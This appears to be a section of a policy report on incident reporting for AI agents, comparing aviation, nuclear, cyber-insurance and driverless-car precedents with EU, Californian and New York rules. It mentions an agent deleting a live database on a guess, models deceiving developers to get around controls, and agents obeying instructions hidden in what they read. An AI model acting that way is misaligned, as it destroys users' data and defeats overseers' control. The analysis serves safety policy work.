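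Trials of the blood-oxygen monitor haven't settled whether it reduces deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which the device cut episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to detect one. Researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 death in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Reporting clearly helped to identify causes and precautions, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it cut deaths tenfold.

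Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to cooperate. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they realised how much of the damage to their own plants they would have to pay for. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, accredit training and pool incident data. Their shared insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply, according to Trout and colleagues. But partial meltdowns were already very rare, and the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the institute's share of the improvement is unclear.

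An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all the others, so each operator had an interest in the others' safety. A wholesaler has much less to fear from a rival's faulty agent and may even gain customers from its failure. The institute also kept most of its findings from the public. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold the institute's reports because they had been supplied voluntarily and weren't normally published. A similar body for agents could make its members safer but teach other deployers very little.

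Seven cyber insurers founded CyberAcuView in June 2021 (Carrier Management, 2021), only after ransomware losses had surged. Insurers must contribute data to receive any. Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* puts CyberAcuView's coverage at 40% to 50% of the American market. The index, which CyberAcuView launched with Perils, combines insurers' losses from any event that costs the industry more than $500 million. This makes it easier to sell catastrophe risk to investors, which may increase the supply of insurance. But the index doesn't show deployers how to prevent losses, and there is no good evidence that CyberAcuView has reduced attacks.

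### Crash reports from driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for agents because they act without a person approving each step and can injure strangers. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. Since a June 2025 revision, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names and can investigate a vehicle or seek a recall.

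In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so the threat of penalties didn't guarantee an honest first report. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. It also recalled the software in 950 cars, which fixed the fault in the whole fleet.

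Even when companies must report crashes, the public may not learn the cause. Tesla, for example, has had its crash descriptions withheld from the public data as confidential business information. The order requiring these reports also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage, such as Waymo. Because there are few fleets and their software changes constantly, it is hard to estimate how many crashes the order has prevented.

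Agents would be harder to regulate this way. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but nobody may notice when an agent corrupts invoices.

### What the law requires of agent deployers

The new AI laws mostly apply to developers or to a few sensitive uses. The table applies the main ones to the deletion of Harrow's order database, using definitions and deadlines from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

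| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Does it cover Harrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | No, an order desk isn't a high-risk use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Specified catastrophic or injurious events, and some dangerous deception by a model | No |
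| New York's RAISE Act | Large model developers | The same events as in California | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody has to | Harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure, communities or the environment | Only if someone reports voluntarily |

Under the EU Act, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must also tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious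 incidents. Trout and colleagues note that much of what companies report under the Act will be available only to regulators.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody is hurt, so developers will have to report some near misses. New York originally planned to require reports only in connection with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it later adopted California's definition, and its law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law would have required a report on the PocketOS incident, because nobody was injured and the risk wasn't catastrophic.

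Other countries have done little to fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 78 instances where it found none. Only two of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance concerned serious incidents.

Older laws sometimes cover failures that AI laws don't. Under European data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, and the responsible company must usually notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If Harrow's agent had deleted European customers' personal records, Harrow might have had to report the deletion. But the report would mainly describe the data and the people affected, so the regulator might never learn which model Harrow had used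 or what permissions the agent had.

A report also needs to reach people who can use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their rules cover near misses, whether institutions share reports or notify the public, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024. A country can have strict reporting duties without having published any such records.

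### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. "Cognitive errors" refers only to visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Here is how the categories might apply to the PocketOS deletion.

| Cause | What it includes | PocketOS example | Evidence needed |
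|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, software around the model | Cursor's guardrails didn't stop the command | Software versions, change records, filter logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and available information | A stray token could delete live data, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation | Token permissions, tool documentation |
| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

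Each cause suggests a different fix. If readers learned from a report only that an agent had misunderstood its task, they might replace the model and leave the token where it was.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, the agent's tools and what they allowed it to do, and redacted logs. The developer and deployer should keep the full logs for investigators, along with records of how the agent got access to each tool and what state the tool was in before and after. The agent's written reasoning can help too, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

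Logs may no longer exist when someone needs them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it normally stored nothing for some approved customers with special agreements. A deployer that discovers corrupted invoices six weeks later would need its own copy of the logs.

Trout and colleagues would also have reports include the estimated losses and the people or companies affected. Reports would be more useful if they also showed how much of the loss fell on the deployer and how much on outsiders after any compensation, and how many similar actions the agent had completed safely. For a near miss, the most important detail is which safeguard worked, because existing records such as the Agent Incident Registry rarely include it.

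Customers and strangers also need a way to report failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Agents can keep producing plausible but wrong results without triggering an alarm, and a customer may be the first to notice.

Removing sensitive details from an incident report can also remove the lesson. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing written accounts with categories broad enough to contain many reports each, so that readers can't identify the firm. In such a system, the stray token at PocketOS might be reported only as "excessive permissions", and readers wouldn't learn to search old files for forgotten credentials. The paper accepts this trade-off and suggests giving investigators and courts more detail than the public.

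### Compulsory reports, voluntary reports and safe harbours

A firm that cares only about money will obey a reporting duty if the expected fine for concealment exceeds the cost of disclosure. Suppose disclosing a serious incident would cost Harrow $100,000 in lawsuits and lost sales, and the regulator discovers one in ten concealed incidents. The fine must then exceed $1 million. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, so the regulator might discover only one in 200. Even if disclosure cost just $20,000, the fine would have to exceed $4 million, which many small firms couldn't pay.

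It therefore makes sense to require reports of serious harm and to encourage reports of near misses by protecting the people who make them. European aviation law requires reports of some events, invites reports of others, and protects reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no comparable near-miss system is widely used for AI. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, alongside a voluntary, anonymous database that both companies and individual employees could use, run by the American standards agency NIST.

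Better reporting can determine whether early deployment is worthwhile. In the earlier extension of Gans's model, with a 40% chance of harm, the value of full adoption would rise from −0.16 to 0.12 if decision makers heard about 70% of harms instead of 30%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a safe harbour for firms that report near misses, either protecting them from liability or giving them credit for good faith. A near miss has no injured victim, so this deprives nobody of compensation. After real harm, the same protection could leave victims to cover their own losses. If Harrow escaped liability by reporting its misdirected lorries, the strangers would lose the $100,000 it owed them for their damaged walls and gates.

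NASA's system avoids this problem because a pilot who reports can escape a fine or suspension but gets no immunity from a victim's lawsuit. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues propose letting a firm keep its internal investigation confidential, even without a lawyer in charge, but requiring it to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Such a rule could keep the frank discussions of Harrow's engineers out of court while giving the strangers the agent's logs. Harrow could still lose the lawsuit, but it would have less reason to avoid investigating.

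Anonymity protects agent deployers less well than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but a report that a car rental software company's agent deleted a Railway volume would identify PocketOS to anyone who had followed the news. Trout and colleagues think that anonymising and combining reports is a solvable problem. It is probably solvable for common failures but much harder for unusual ones, from which other deployers may learn the most.

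### Paying for controlled trials

More openness can also give firms more reason to wait for their rivals. A government could offset this by paying one firm to go first, on condition that it publish the results. In the earlier two-firm example, a payment of slightly more than 0.20 would be enough. With ten similar firms, the other nine would each gain 0.54 from the knowledge, or 4.86 in total.

A grant contract could require full logs, an independent evaluator and a fund to compensate outsiders. It could also require the firm to count its agent's successful actions, so the results would include a failure rate, which voluntary reports can't provide. Unlike a legal duty to report, a grant also pays the firm for the information it shares.

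Government subsidies might go to firms that would have deployed anyway. Careful firms are also more likely than careless ones to accept an independent evaluator, so subsidized trials could miss failures caused by carelessness. Grants would therefore work best for questions that a small trial can answer, such as whether a confirmation step stops agents from deleting live data. Incident reports would be used alongside them to reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

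### Cost, over-reporting and help to attackers

Reporting is hardest on small firms, which rarely have staff to investigate a failure. If a report took 20 hours at $50 an hour, Harrow would pay $1,000 for a report that mainly helped others. Vendors could reduce this cost by filling in the model version, tools and actions automatically. Reviewers of the study by Trout and colleagues worried that one system for every industry would be too vague or too burdensome. Trout and colleagues suggest limiting the system to general kinds of agent failure and leaving industry-specific details to existing regulators.

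Too many reports could make the important ones hard to find. If 10,000 firms each run an agent that takes 10,000 actions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, the agents make a million mistakes a year. By comparison, NASA has recently received about 100,000 aviation reports a year. A regulator could ask for individual reports only when an agent caused serious harm or a safeguard stopped an irreversible action, and collect totals for other mistakes. It could also use the totals to see whether mistakes were becoming less common.

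Publishing weaknesses could help attackers, but many useful findings carry little risk. Trout and colleagues point out that data on how often an agent gives false answers can't help an attacker. Most lessons from accidental deletions can't either. When attackers could exploit a weakness, security researchers usually give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. Microsoft, for example, fixed the Copilot email flaw after researchers reported it.

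This approach works less well for a weakness that vendors can't fully fix, such as agents' tendency to obey instructions hidden in what they read. Regulators could withhold the exact wording of a successful attack but publish which permissions made it damaging. Attackers already know such attacks are possible, but a deployer unaware of them may give an agent access to both strangers' emails and private data.
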